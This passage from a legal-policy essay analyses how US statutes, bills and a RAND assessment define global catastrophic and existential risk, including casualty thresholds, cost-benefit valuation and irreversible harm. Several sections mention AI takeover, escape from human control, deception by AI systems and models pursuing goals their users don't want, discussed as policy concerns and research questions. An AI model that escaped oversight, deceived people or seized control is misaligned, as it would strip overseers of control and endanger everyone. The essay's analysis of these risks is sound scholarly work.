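| Global catastrophic risk | Events that would "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization" | Events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that can bring about "significant harm or destruction of human civilization" worldwide, or human extinction | Threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |

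As introduced in June, the bill defined existential risk more simply, as "the risk of human extinction". The longer wording may also cover an outcome that leads to extinction later. If a disaster left everyone infertile, humanity would not yet be extinct, but the disaster would be an outcome that "would result in" extinction.

Removing the word "destroy" probably changes nothing, because destroying civilization also harms it. The change to the definition of threats is stranger, because the enacted text defines existential threats without mentioning extinction. The failure of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify, so a long collapse of one country's power grid would arguably count. Extinction remains within the Act's scope only because the required report must also cover "existential risk", which the Act defines separately.

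The Senate bill assigned the work to the President, supported by an interagency committee that included the Director of National Intelligence. The enacted law assigns it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must consult officials from many departments. The law does not list the intelligence director among them, and it drops the bill's requirement that the report review whether intelligence collection and early-warning systems are good enough to detect these threats.

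### What the Act requires

Section 823 of the U.S. Code title requires the Secretary to report to Congress within a year of the Act's passage and every ten years after that. Each report must give expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must analyze each of the most worrying threats, forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade, and recommend legislation where appropriate. It must also include a comprehensive list of possible threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood".

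That last requirement goes further than SB 53, whose word "material" may exclude very small probabilities, because Congress told its agencies to consider the improbable disasters that matter most to Bostrom and Greaves.

Even under this Act, officials must study extinction but plan for a smaller event. The Secretary must add to each federal emergency plan an annex on looking after civilians in a "catastrophic incident", a term for disasters that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure are out of action, state governments are largely inoperable, and the military is busy fighting or otherwise unable to help much. The annex must explain how to provide for people's basic needs in those conditions, which only makes sense if there are survivors.

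Congress set no deadline for the annex, although the Senate bill would have required an equivalent strategy within a year. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year after the annex is added, and a report to Congress is due within a year after the exercise. If the annex is never written, neither deadline takes effect.

All of these duties fall on federal officials. Under the U.S. Code provisions, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. Even if the Secretary concluded that an AI model threatened everyone on earth, the Act would give the Secretary no new power over the company that built it.

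### RAND's assessment of AI

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the first assessment to a federally funded research center that the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy institute, runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six hazards. They took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and treated synthetic biology under pandemics. Their results do not necessarily represent the department's views. The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (November 13, 2024) reported that the department had published the assessment two weeks earlier. That was about ten months after the Act's deadline for a report to Congress.

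The RAND team interpreted the Act's terms broadly. They noted that even extinction is open to interpretation, since some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, and people disagree about whether uploaded minds or other successors would be human. They therefore looked beyond the number of deaths, to effects such as lost well-being and unstable institutions. They also counted slow disasters as global catastrophic risks, such as the gradual integration of AI into critical infrastructure until civilization collapses. This example is close to the gradual handover in Case E, which would be very hard to cover under a definition that requires a single incident.

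Willis and colleagues also considered a numerical threshold, which a paper for the United Nations disaster-reduction office set at more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. They object that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and heart disease more than 20 million, so the figure alone would make ordinary illness a global catastrophe every year. They also think such a threshold neglects slow harms and damage to government or quality of life, so they use it only alongside other measures. The UN paper's death threshold is 200,000 times California's and its dollar threshold 10,000 times California's, but the objections to using a number alone apply to California's thresholds too.

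The assessment is cautious and rather skeptical about AI. Its main claim is that AI makes other dangers worse. An asteroid or a nuclear weapon does physical damage directly, whereas AI has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect" and works through human decisions and existing systems. AI can cause harm because malicious people use it or because it pursues goals that don't match what its users want. For example, a faulty decision-support system might convince a leader that an enemy missile attack was under way. AI might also help someone design a pathogen, although the person would still need the equipment to make it.

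The authors call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", which is a technical term. It means that analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, which models describe the situation, which probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. The last of these is the same difficulty that troubles philosophical definitions of lost potential. They say there is little empirical evidence about AI risk and little rigorous modeling. They offer no probability of their own but report several surveys:

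- In 2022 the median of 559 machine-learning researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent.
- An identical survey in 2016 also gave 5 percent, and a similar one in 2019 gave 2 percent.
- In another study 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.

The assessment discusses AI takeover and global human disempowerment under a separate heading. It treats their likelihood over a hundred years as unknowable. For the next 30 years, it finds "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur", and it describes the scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical circles. The two works it cites for the 30-year claim support it only indirectly, since they concern AI consciousness and whether new abilities in large models really appear suddenly. The claim is also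 hard to reconcile with deep uncertainty. If nobody has credible probabilities for AI catastrophe, a lack of compelling evidence is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to conclude that the chance is small. The estimate of 5 percent by 2050 falls within the Act's 30-year period, and the Act specifically asks for expert estimates. But many of the 80 participants already studied existential risk, and a survey of opinions is weak evidence about an unprecedented event.

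A second disagreement is over what counts as a catastrophe. The assessment asks what a highly capable AI would have to do, after humans had lost control of it, to create a global catastrophic risk. Ord would find the question odd, because under his definition a permanent loss of control that leaves humanity with a far worse future is already a catastrophe. The assessment's own summary lists human disempowerment among the most significant possible consequences of AI, so the assessment seems inconsistent on this point.

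Their proposals follow from their view of the evidence. They recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and detailed plans only where the evidence is adequate. They mention pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as one possible measure. They list no options for recovery after an AI catastrophe because, they say, nobody knows what form it would take.

The 2024 assessment uses GPT-4 as an example of a large language model. The next report the Act requires is due around December 2033. A ten-year interval may be sensible for supervolcanoes, since the assessment projects that their risk will remain steady, but it projects that AI risk will grow over the coming decade as the technology improves and spreads. Unless the Secretary reports early, Congress will get no official update under the Act until the next required report.

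### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, would involve AI companies much more directly in the study of existential threats. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. The developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not deploy the system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

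The word "existential" appears twice in the bill, both times in instructions to the government. The program must help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy must also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that evaluates, among other things, the potential for tested systems to pose "existential risks to humanity". The plan must be updated every year, which suits AI much better than every ten years. The bill defines neither phrase and doesn't refer to the 2022 definition. Since it lists escape from human oversight separately, the phrases probably mean extinction or something close to it.

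A company's duties under the bill depend only on how much computing power it used, not on what testing finds. If the program tested a model and concluded that it might kill everyone, the developer would have met its obligation by taking part, and nothing in the bill would stop it from releasing the model. The finding would go to Congress, together with options that could include nationalization. In February 2026 the bill was still a proposal before the U.S. Senate, according to the AGORA database.

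The bill's other definitions cover related risks but do not name extinction. An "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, deception by an AI system and a significant erosion of civil liberties, with no minimum number of deaths. The definition of "artificial superintelligence" includes a capacity for self-modification that might escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". Both terms guide the program's tests and recommendations, but neither triggers a duty for a developer.

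### The data center moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, is the hardest of these texts to fit into the pattern. Its findings, which explain why Congress is acting but impose no obligations, quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out", although the word "extinction" never appears.

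The operative part would bar private companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes further laws. Those laws would have to ensure, among other things, that the government reviews AI products before release so that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". That phrase is broader than extinction, since a permanent dictatorship would also threaten humanity's future.

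No company could satisfy that condition, because only Congress can pass the required laws. A builder would need to know whether its project met the bill's definition of an AI data center, which depends on use for AI at scale or on features such as power capacity above 20 megawatts. It would not have to assess whether its models threatened humanity. A later law might require that assessment, but this bill does not set that law's terms.

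The export clause comes closer to making the phrase affect a particular company. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill calls for. The Secretary would have to consider whether a country's laws protected the future of humanity, and a chip maker could lose a sale as a result. This is only a partial counterexample, because the danger to humanity enters the rule through a cross-reference, and the Secretary assesses a country's laws, not the danger of a model. The phrase might also rarely decide a case, because the same list requires union jobs and protection against higher electricity bills, and few if any countries have laws covering all of it.

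### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

International law had already dealt with a similar problem. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 8, 1996, the Court wrote that these weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". That would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition and, very probably, under the 2022 Act's.

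The Court's reasoning mentioned the possible destruction of all civilization, but the Court did not turn this into a rule, and the exception it left open concerned the survival of a single state. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and forbids unnecessary suffering. But it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, arguing that nuclear weapons were illegal in all circumstances. An advisory opinion doesn't itself bind states, and no company was involved.

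### How far the pattern holds

In these texts, danger to all of humanity appears mainly in orders to conduct studies, in findings and in judicial reasoning. Developers' duties depend on computing power, or on the thresholds and listed causes in laws such as SB 53. The sample is small, and the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a different kind of law because it would prohibit a technology outright. The export clause in S. 4214 is a partial exception, but Congress has not passed that bill.

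The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is a better counterexample. Under the Act, a species is endangered if it is "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range". Once an endangered animal is on the federal list, the Act forbids anyone, including a company, to kill or harm it without permission. The risk of extinction can therefore trigger duties for private companies. But a federal agency estimates the species' chances from the best available data and publishes the result, so a landowner only has to check the list. Biologists can also count the remaining animals and compare them with species that have already died out, but nobody has a comparable record for the extinction of humanity by AI.

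## Whether a threshold of fifty deaths covers the death of everyone

A law can cover an outcome without naming it. A 30 mph speed limit doesn't mention driving at 100, but it forbids it all the same. Someone could defend the current definitions of catastrophic risk by making the same kind of argument about extinction:

1. An event that kills every human being kills more than 50 people.
2. The definition sets a minimum number of deaths and no maximum.
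3. So a law that covers a risk of 51 deaths also covers a risk of extinction.

Both premises hold for California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act. But the conclusion follows only if the risk also meets the parts of the definition besides the number of deaths, such as the list of causes and the single-incident requirement.

### Cases A and B

Case B, in which an engineered pandemic kills everyone, can meet every element. Suppose a frontier model gives terrorists expert-level help to make and release a lethal virus. Help with biological weapons is on the list of causes. The deaths would occur over months and on every continent, but they would all arise from one release, which a court would very probably treat as a single incident.

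However, the argument fails for some pandemics. If a laboratory used the model to alter a virus for vaccine research and the virus escaped, it probably would not count as a "weapon". Unless the model had also evaded control or committed one of the listed crimes on its own, the definition might not cover the risk, although just as many people would die.

If the cause of Case B is on the list, and the attackers who kill 60 people in Case A used a nerve agent that the model taught them to make, both cases trigger the same duties. Under SB 53, a large developer must plan for and report on both risks in the same way, and it faces the same maximum penalty if it doesn't. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would also apply to both, though it would have no effect in Case B because everyone would be dead.

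The argument that a fifty-death threshold also covers the death of everyone has some practical value, because many precautions against a small attack also work against a large one. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about growing dangerous pathogens and protects its weights from theft reduces the risk of both an outbreak that kills 60 people and one that kills everyone.

### Parfit's three outcomes

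But a threshold doesn't rank the outcomes above it. The philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a comparison that shows why this might matter. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on him, *Derek Parfit*, lists the three outcomes he compared:

- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people;
- a nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone, each worse than the one before. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the partial war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the total war prevents everything that later generations might have done. With today's population of about 8 billion, the partial war would leave about 80 million survivors. If an AI model helped to bring about either war, the death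 toll would pass the threshold of 50, and the definition would treat the two alike.

Public opinion on Parfit's comparison depends on how researchers ask the question. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, cite a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber in which only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A legislature that treats the two wars alike is therefore close to most people's first reaction, but that reaction doesn't seem very stable.

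A defender of the threshold can reply that a trigger doesn't need to rank outcomes, because other parts of the law can. Murder is the same offence whether the killer has one victim or ten, and the judge accounts for the difference at sentencing. Similarly, an AI statute could use 50 deaths to decide when a developer has duties, and leave the ranking to the safety plan or the penalty.

This is a good reply in principle, but current laws do little of that ranking. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, however large the danger. Developers may use several tiers of thresholds in their frameworks, but they don't have to. The FRONTIER Act would go slightly further by requiring the largest developers to hire independent verifiers, who would decide how often to report based on the "nature, severity, and evolution" of the risks, with at least one report every six months. Its maximum fines,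 $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order, would still not depend on the size of the danger.

### A small likely disaster and a large unlikely one

Risks that meet the same unranked threshold can differ greatly in expected deaths, meaning probability multiplied by deaths. A 1 percent chance that 100 people die gives 1 expected death, while a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 billion people die gives 800,000.

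US agencies can convert these figures into dollars. They use surveys, or the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, to estimate what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, then scale that amount up to one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department has since updated, puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 lives, so the casualty and property thresholds in the statutes are roughly consistent.

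| | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 800,000 |
| Average person's chance of dying from it | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value at $14.2 million per life | $14.2 million | $11.36 trillion |

The dollar value of Y depends on applying an American price to the whole world. Among the 330 million Americans alone, Y amounts to 33,000 expected deaths, or about $469 billion, which is still 33,000 times the value of X. The price suits Y quite well, because agencies often derive it from risks of about 1 in 10,000 per person.

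Both risks have to be "foreseeable and material" to count as catastrophic. X probably passes, because Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, showed that small groups will attempt this kind of attack. Nothing like Y has happened, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 could come only from expert judgement. But courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not its full extent, and death from an engineered disease is foreseeable even if the death of everyone is hard to imagine.

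Materiality is the harder requirement for Y to meet. Suppose a developer treats a risk as material only if its probability is above 1 in 1,000. X qualifies and Y doesn't, although Y has 800,000 times as many expected deaths. The developer would cover X in its framework and leave Y out. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum probability, but it doesn't forbid a developer from adopting one, and readers of the published framework might never learn that the company had considered Y.

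The floor is especially troubling when many companies apply it separately. The definition concerns what a developer does with a frontier model, so each company can consider only its own share of the danger. If 100 models each carried an independent 0.01 percent risk of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 1 percent, yet every developer could call its own share immaterial.

American courts have other ways to think about small risks. The securities rule in *Basic v. Levinson* weighs an event's probability against its magnitude. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty of care depends on how likely the barge is to break loose, how much damage it would do, and how burdensome the precautions are. On this approach, Y matters far more than X.

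A test based on individual risk could reverse the result of the developer's floor. In a 1980 case about workplace benzene, a plurality of the Supreme Court suggested that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death might well be significant, but that a 1 in a billion risk clearly was not. Y exposes everyone to a risk of 1 in 10,000, which lies between those figures. X exposes the average person to a risk of 1 in 8 billion, though people near the attack face a much higher one. None of these cases concerned AI, and a court could reasonably decline to follow any of them.

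### When it is right to ignore a tiny risk

Ignoring very small probabilities is sometimes correct. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading advocate of economic analysis in law, discussed an example. Some people had worried that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same matter until it had consumed the earth.

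*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, gives the estimates that scientists produced when the accelerator started up in 2000. A team at the European laboratory CERN put the upper bound on the probability at 1 in 500 million per year. Brookhaven's team put it at 1 in 500,000, with alternative figures of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under other assumptions. With about 6 billion people alive, Brookhaven's alternative figures imply between about 0.01 and 120,000 expected deaths a year.

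According to a writer for The Harvard Crimson, Posner's figures came to about 600 expected deaths. The writer then asked Harvard's experimental physicists about the danger, and they unanimously told him it wasn't real. One of them, Gary Feldman, wrote to the newspaper that the risk was "sufficiently close to zero that risk-benefit analysis is not helpful". Parson adds that later work strengthened the theoretical case that the disaster is impossible.

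Multiplying a tiny probability by 8 billion deaths can make a baseless worry look urgent. The case for counting Y depends on whether the 1 in 10,000 reflects evidence or only an inability to rule something out. For AI as a whole, researchers' estimates are much higher than 1 in 10,000. The median answer in the 2022 survey that RAND cited was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That survey is weak evidence, but unlike the physicists, the researchers did not dismiss the danger.

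### Posner's cost-benefit approach

Posner argued that society was doing too little about extreme risks and that a simple cost-benefit analysis could show this, even with rough probabilities. He concentrated on asteroids, accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance.

Asteroids are Parson's best example. He reports an expected toll of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. An impact big enough to kill most or all people happens only once every 50 to 100 million years, but astronomers can foresee it. By 2006 they had catalogued 159 of perhaps 200 to 250 large asteroids that come dangerously close to Earth. So an extremely improbable disaster can be foreseeable when people understand its mechanism.

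For bioterrorism, where no such record exists, Posner worked backwards from spending. According to Reason, he priced a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion: $7 million for each life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending about $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss gives 1 in 500,000. Assuming the research would eliminate the risk, the spending is enough only if the annual chance of such an attack is no higher than that. With this method, officials don't need to know the exact probability, only whether it is above or below the implied one.

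Posner's prices were inconsistent. The Mises Institute, which is hostile to his approach, reports that he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each person then alive. That is less than his figure for the deaths of 100 million Americans. Posner may have meant the lower figure as a cautious minimum, but the two figures can't both be estimates of the same kind of loss. The Mises critic objects that nobody can put a price on such things. That objection is too broad, since agencies already price small risks to life when they regulate roads, but it is stronger against a price for certain extinction.

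Parson reaches a similar verdict on the book as a whole. He is persuaded that each risk deserves more effort, but says Posner's arguments depend on facts specific to each risk. He says the general method doesn't hold up well because Posner develops it thinly and applies it unevenly.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Posner thought that analysts had to modify conventional cost-benefit analysis before applying it to catastrophes, according to *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Resources for the Future's announcement of a talk he gave. Shulman and Thornley make the bolder claim that the standard method already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

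They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and start from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophe, so the risk of a global catastrophe may be higher. Together these give at least a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade. An average American then has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

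Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures, including better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, each American's risk would fall by about 0.055 points:

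```
0.055% × 330 million Americans     = 181,500 expected lives
181,500 × $7 million per life      ≈ $1.27 trillion
$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10           ≈ $646 billion
```

The last line discounts the benefit at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end. The $7 million is the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021. At the department's current figure of $14.2 million, the same calculation gives about $1.31 trillion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to people alive in 2025, so Shulman and Thornley count $517 billion in benefits for them alone. They consider a 0.5-point reduction more realistic, which would make the benefits more than 5 times the cost. With less cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate as well, the ratio exceeds 20.

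The estimated reduction in risk is the least well supported number. Shulman and Thornley claim that, among the enormous set of possible worlds that fit the current evidence, the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They admit that they lack space to defend this claim fully. On their most cautious assumptions, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so a reduction of 0.05 points would not justify the cost.

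The case for the proposed spending is stronger for pandemics than for AI because it doesn't rely on guesses about unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. AI has no comparable record, but the AI measures make up only about $10 billion of the total. On the same cautious assumptions, they would pay for themselves if they cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

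The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck object to the method. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they argue that conventional analysis can fail for global disasters because each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects how much society should pay to avoid the others. Analysts therefore can't evaluate each project alone and fund everything that passes. This problem is probably modest for a program that costs each American about $120 a year, but it would matter more for very expensive measures, such as halting a whole technology.

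Whether removing Y is worth the cost could also depend on whose lives analysts count. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that reducing the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percent, the size of Y, would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If Y is the risk in a single year, removing it is worth $11.36 trillion when analysts count everyone's death, which is more than the highest cost estimate, but $469 billion when they count only Americans' deaths, which is less.

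Shulman and Thornley don't ask governments to adopt Parfit's ranking. They think a policy that accepted extreme costs today for tiny reductions in existential risk would lose democratic support. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify most of the best measures anyway, and that further spending would bring steeply diminishing returns. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization, because these would save few of the people now alive. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Without that extra willingness to pay, Y ranks far above X in cost-benefit analysis, but a war that kills everyone counts as only about 1 percent worse than one that kills 99 percent.

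### The FRONTIER Act's balancing standard

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring some of this reasoning into the regulation of AI developers. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as precautions that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of each. Unlike the 50-person threshold, this standard takes account of how many deaths there are beyond 50, so a verifier who applied it consistently would give Y enormously more weight than X.

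However, Y is weighed only if it counts as a catastrophic risk, which the bill's definition requires to be "foreseeable and material". If a verifier decides that a 1 in 10,000 chance is not material, Y gets no weight.

The bill also doesn't specify how to value a life, whether foreign deaths count, or how to measure a model's benefits. Organizations applying for a license as verifiers would propose their own metrics, and a Commerce Department official would judge whether they are adequate. One verifier might value Y at $11.36 trillion and another at $469 billion. A model with anticipated benefits of $1 trillion would then fail with the first verifier and pass with the second. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, considers this flexibility the bill's greatest virtue, because technical standards fixed in a statute would soon become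 outdated.

A more serious problem is that the standard compares total benefits with total risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend another safeguard whenever it is worth more than it costs. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $20 trillion and poses risk Y, and its developer could halve that risk for $1 billion. The safeguard would be worth $5.68 trillion, but the developer would meet the standard without it, because the $20 trillion in benefits exceeds the $11.36 trillion value of the risk. The standard therefore permits a greater risk of extinction from more useful models.

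The verifiers would assess only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and so avoid assessment. If a verifier found a shortfall that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For other shortfalls, the company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond. The bill doesn't set a fine for inadequate precautions, though later regulations could require the company to correct them.

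## Irreversible harm

The casualty thresholds in American AI laws do not cover what happens to the survivors afterward. Writers on existential risk care mainly about whether humanity ever recovers, so irreversibility seems an obvious addition to a legal definition. Courts and environmental agencies have used the concept for decades, but they usually apply it to much smaller harms.

### Three meanings of the word

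The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. If someone plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. A wrecked refrigerator is gone too, even if the shop has an identical one. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it. Three meanings matter here:

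- Irrevocable loss: nobody can bring back what was lost. Every death is an irrevocable loss.
- Irreparable harm: money can't make up for the loss. This is roughly what judges mean when they decide whether to stop something before a trial.
- Unrecoverable state: the world is in a condition that it will never get out of.

Bostrom and Ord are concerned with harm that leaves the world in an unrecoverable state. The 60 deaths in Case A are irrevocable and irreparable, but the world carries on much as before. A warehouse fire destroys particular goods irrevocably, but the loss is reparable because an insurer can pay for them. A permanent AI takeover would be an unrecoverable state even if almost nobody died. A statute that said only "irreversible harm" would either cover every fatal accident or need a further definition.

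Leaked model weights show how the meanings of "irreversible" can differ in AI. Once copies are on the internet, the developer can't recall them, so the loss of control over the file is irrevocable. The harm that results depends on what the model can do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a loss of control only makes sense relative to a person or body, the system they run and their goals. Losing control of a subsystem may leave the larger goals intact, or the loss may become permanent and spread to higher levels, as it did on the Titanic, where the captain lost command of the ship and then his life.

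### Case C and the problem of proof

In Case C, civilization collapses, half of humanity dies, and the survivors rebuild. About 4 billion deaths is 80 million times California's casualty threshold and 400 times the UN paper's threshold of 10 million, which RAND thought too crude to use alone. If one of the causes listed in SB 53 produced the collapse in a single incident, the risk of that collapse would be a catastrophic risk under the law.

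Case C may still not be an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, which threaten something like several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. Case C easily qualifies as catastrophic. But 4 billion people would survive, about as many as were alive in 1974, and if they regain roughly the prospects they had before, the loss of potential is small or temporary.

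Sienicki and Sienicki point out that whether survivors can rebuild depends on what they have left, such as knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction. Recovery could also take centuries and still count as recovery.

The people living through the collapse wouldn't know they were in Case C, because half the world would be dead and the power would be off whether or not recovery followed. This matters for Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which depends on lost expected value. Suppose that a full recovery would restore all the value of humanity's future and that failure to recover would leave none. If the chance of recovery is 90 percent, expected value has fallen by 10 percent, which most people wouldn't call existential. If the chance is 20 percent, expected value has fallen by 80 percent, and the collapse is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if the survivors later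 recover. On a definition that requires permanent loss of potential, that recovery would show that the collapse was never an existential catastrophe.

Failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove permanence, but it is evidence of it, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how that evidence builds up. Suppose that a collapse is equally likely to be permanent or recoverable, and that a recoverable one has a 60 percent chance of ending in any given century. Then, after n centuries without recovery:

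```
P(permanent) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4^n)

n = 1:  71%
n = 2:  86%
n = 5:  99%
```

The probability that a harm is irreversible can approach certainty but never reach it in court, because conclusive proof would require that nobody was left to recover, and then no court would exist to hear the evidence.

Some losses can be confirmed as permanent quickly. A doctor can certify that a death is permanent within minutes, because medicine explains why bodies don't revive. Biologists can be nearly as sure about a species once its last member has died. In both cases a well-tested theory makes waiting unnecessary. Nobody has a theory like that for the collapse of a global industrial civilization, because none has ever collapsed. For Case C, permanence can therefore be proved or disproved only after the fact, and any earlier judgment is a forecast.

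### How courts and environmental law use irreversibility

Existing law seldom requires proof that a harm will be permanent. It sets an easier standard and specifies who must meet it and when.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops someone from acting until a trial decides who is right. The applicant must show, before the harm occurs, that the harm would be irreparable. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that this harm must be likely, not just possible. The applicant must also show that it will probably win the case, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

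Courts of appeals used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, so an agency that broke the rules would usually face an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in *Amoco v. Village of Gambell* (1987), but said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages" and is often long-lasting or permanent. Sunstein notes that the Court didn't explain the remark about money, and he reads it as an implicit admission that some losses can't be converted into money.

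A judge in such a case has to predict whether the harm will happen, but not how long it will last, since a whale's death is obviously permanent. The same reasoning applies equally to Case A and Case B. Two other requirements are harder to meet. The harm must be "likely", and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is not. A plaintiff who wants to stop the release of a model also needs a law that the release would break, and SB 53 doesn't provide one.

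The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to describe the effects of major projects before approving them, including any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources. In 2023, Congress limited this requirement to federal resources. The agency must identify what it would commit, such as land under a dam or ore from a mine, but it doesn't have to prove that anything will be lost, and no minimum probability applies. Once the agency has done this properly, the Act doesn't stop it from approving the project.

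A purely procedural duty can still matter because of its timing. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), about a proposed cargo port on an undeveloped island in Maine, Judge Stephen Breyer reasoned that the harm occurs when officials decide without the analysis, because they are then more likely to damage the environment and are reluctant to tear down a finished project. A late review can't undo that commitment. The same could be true of a company that has spent billions of dollars training a model, but the Act covers federal decisions, and a company's release of a model normally isn't one.

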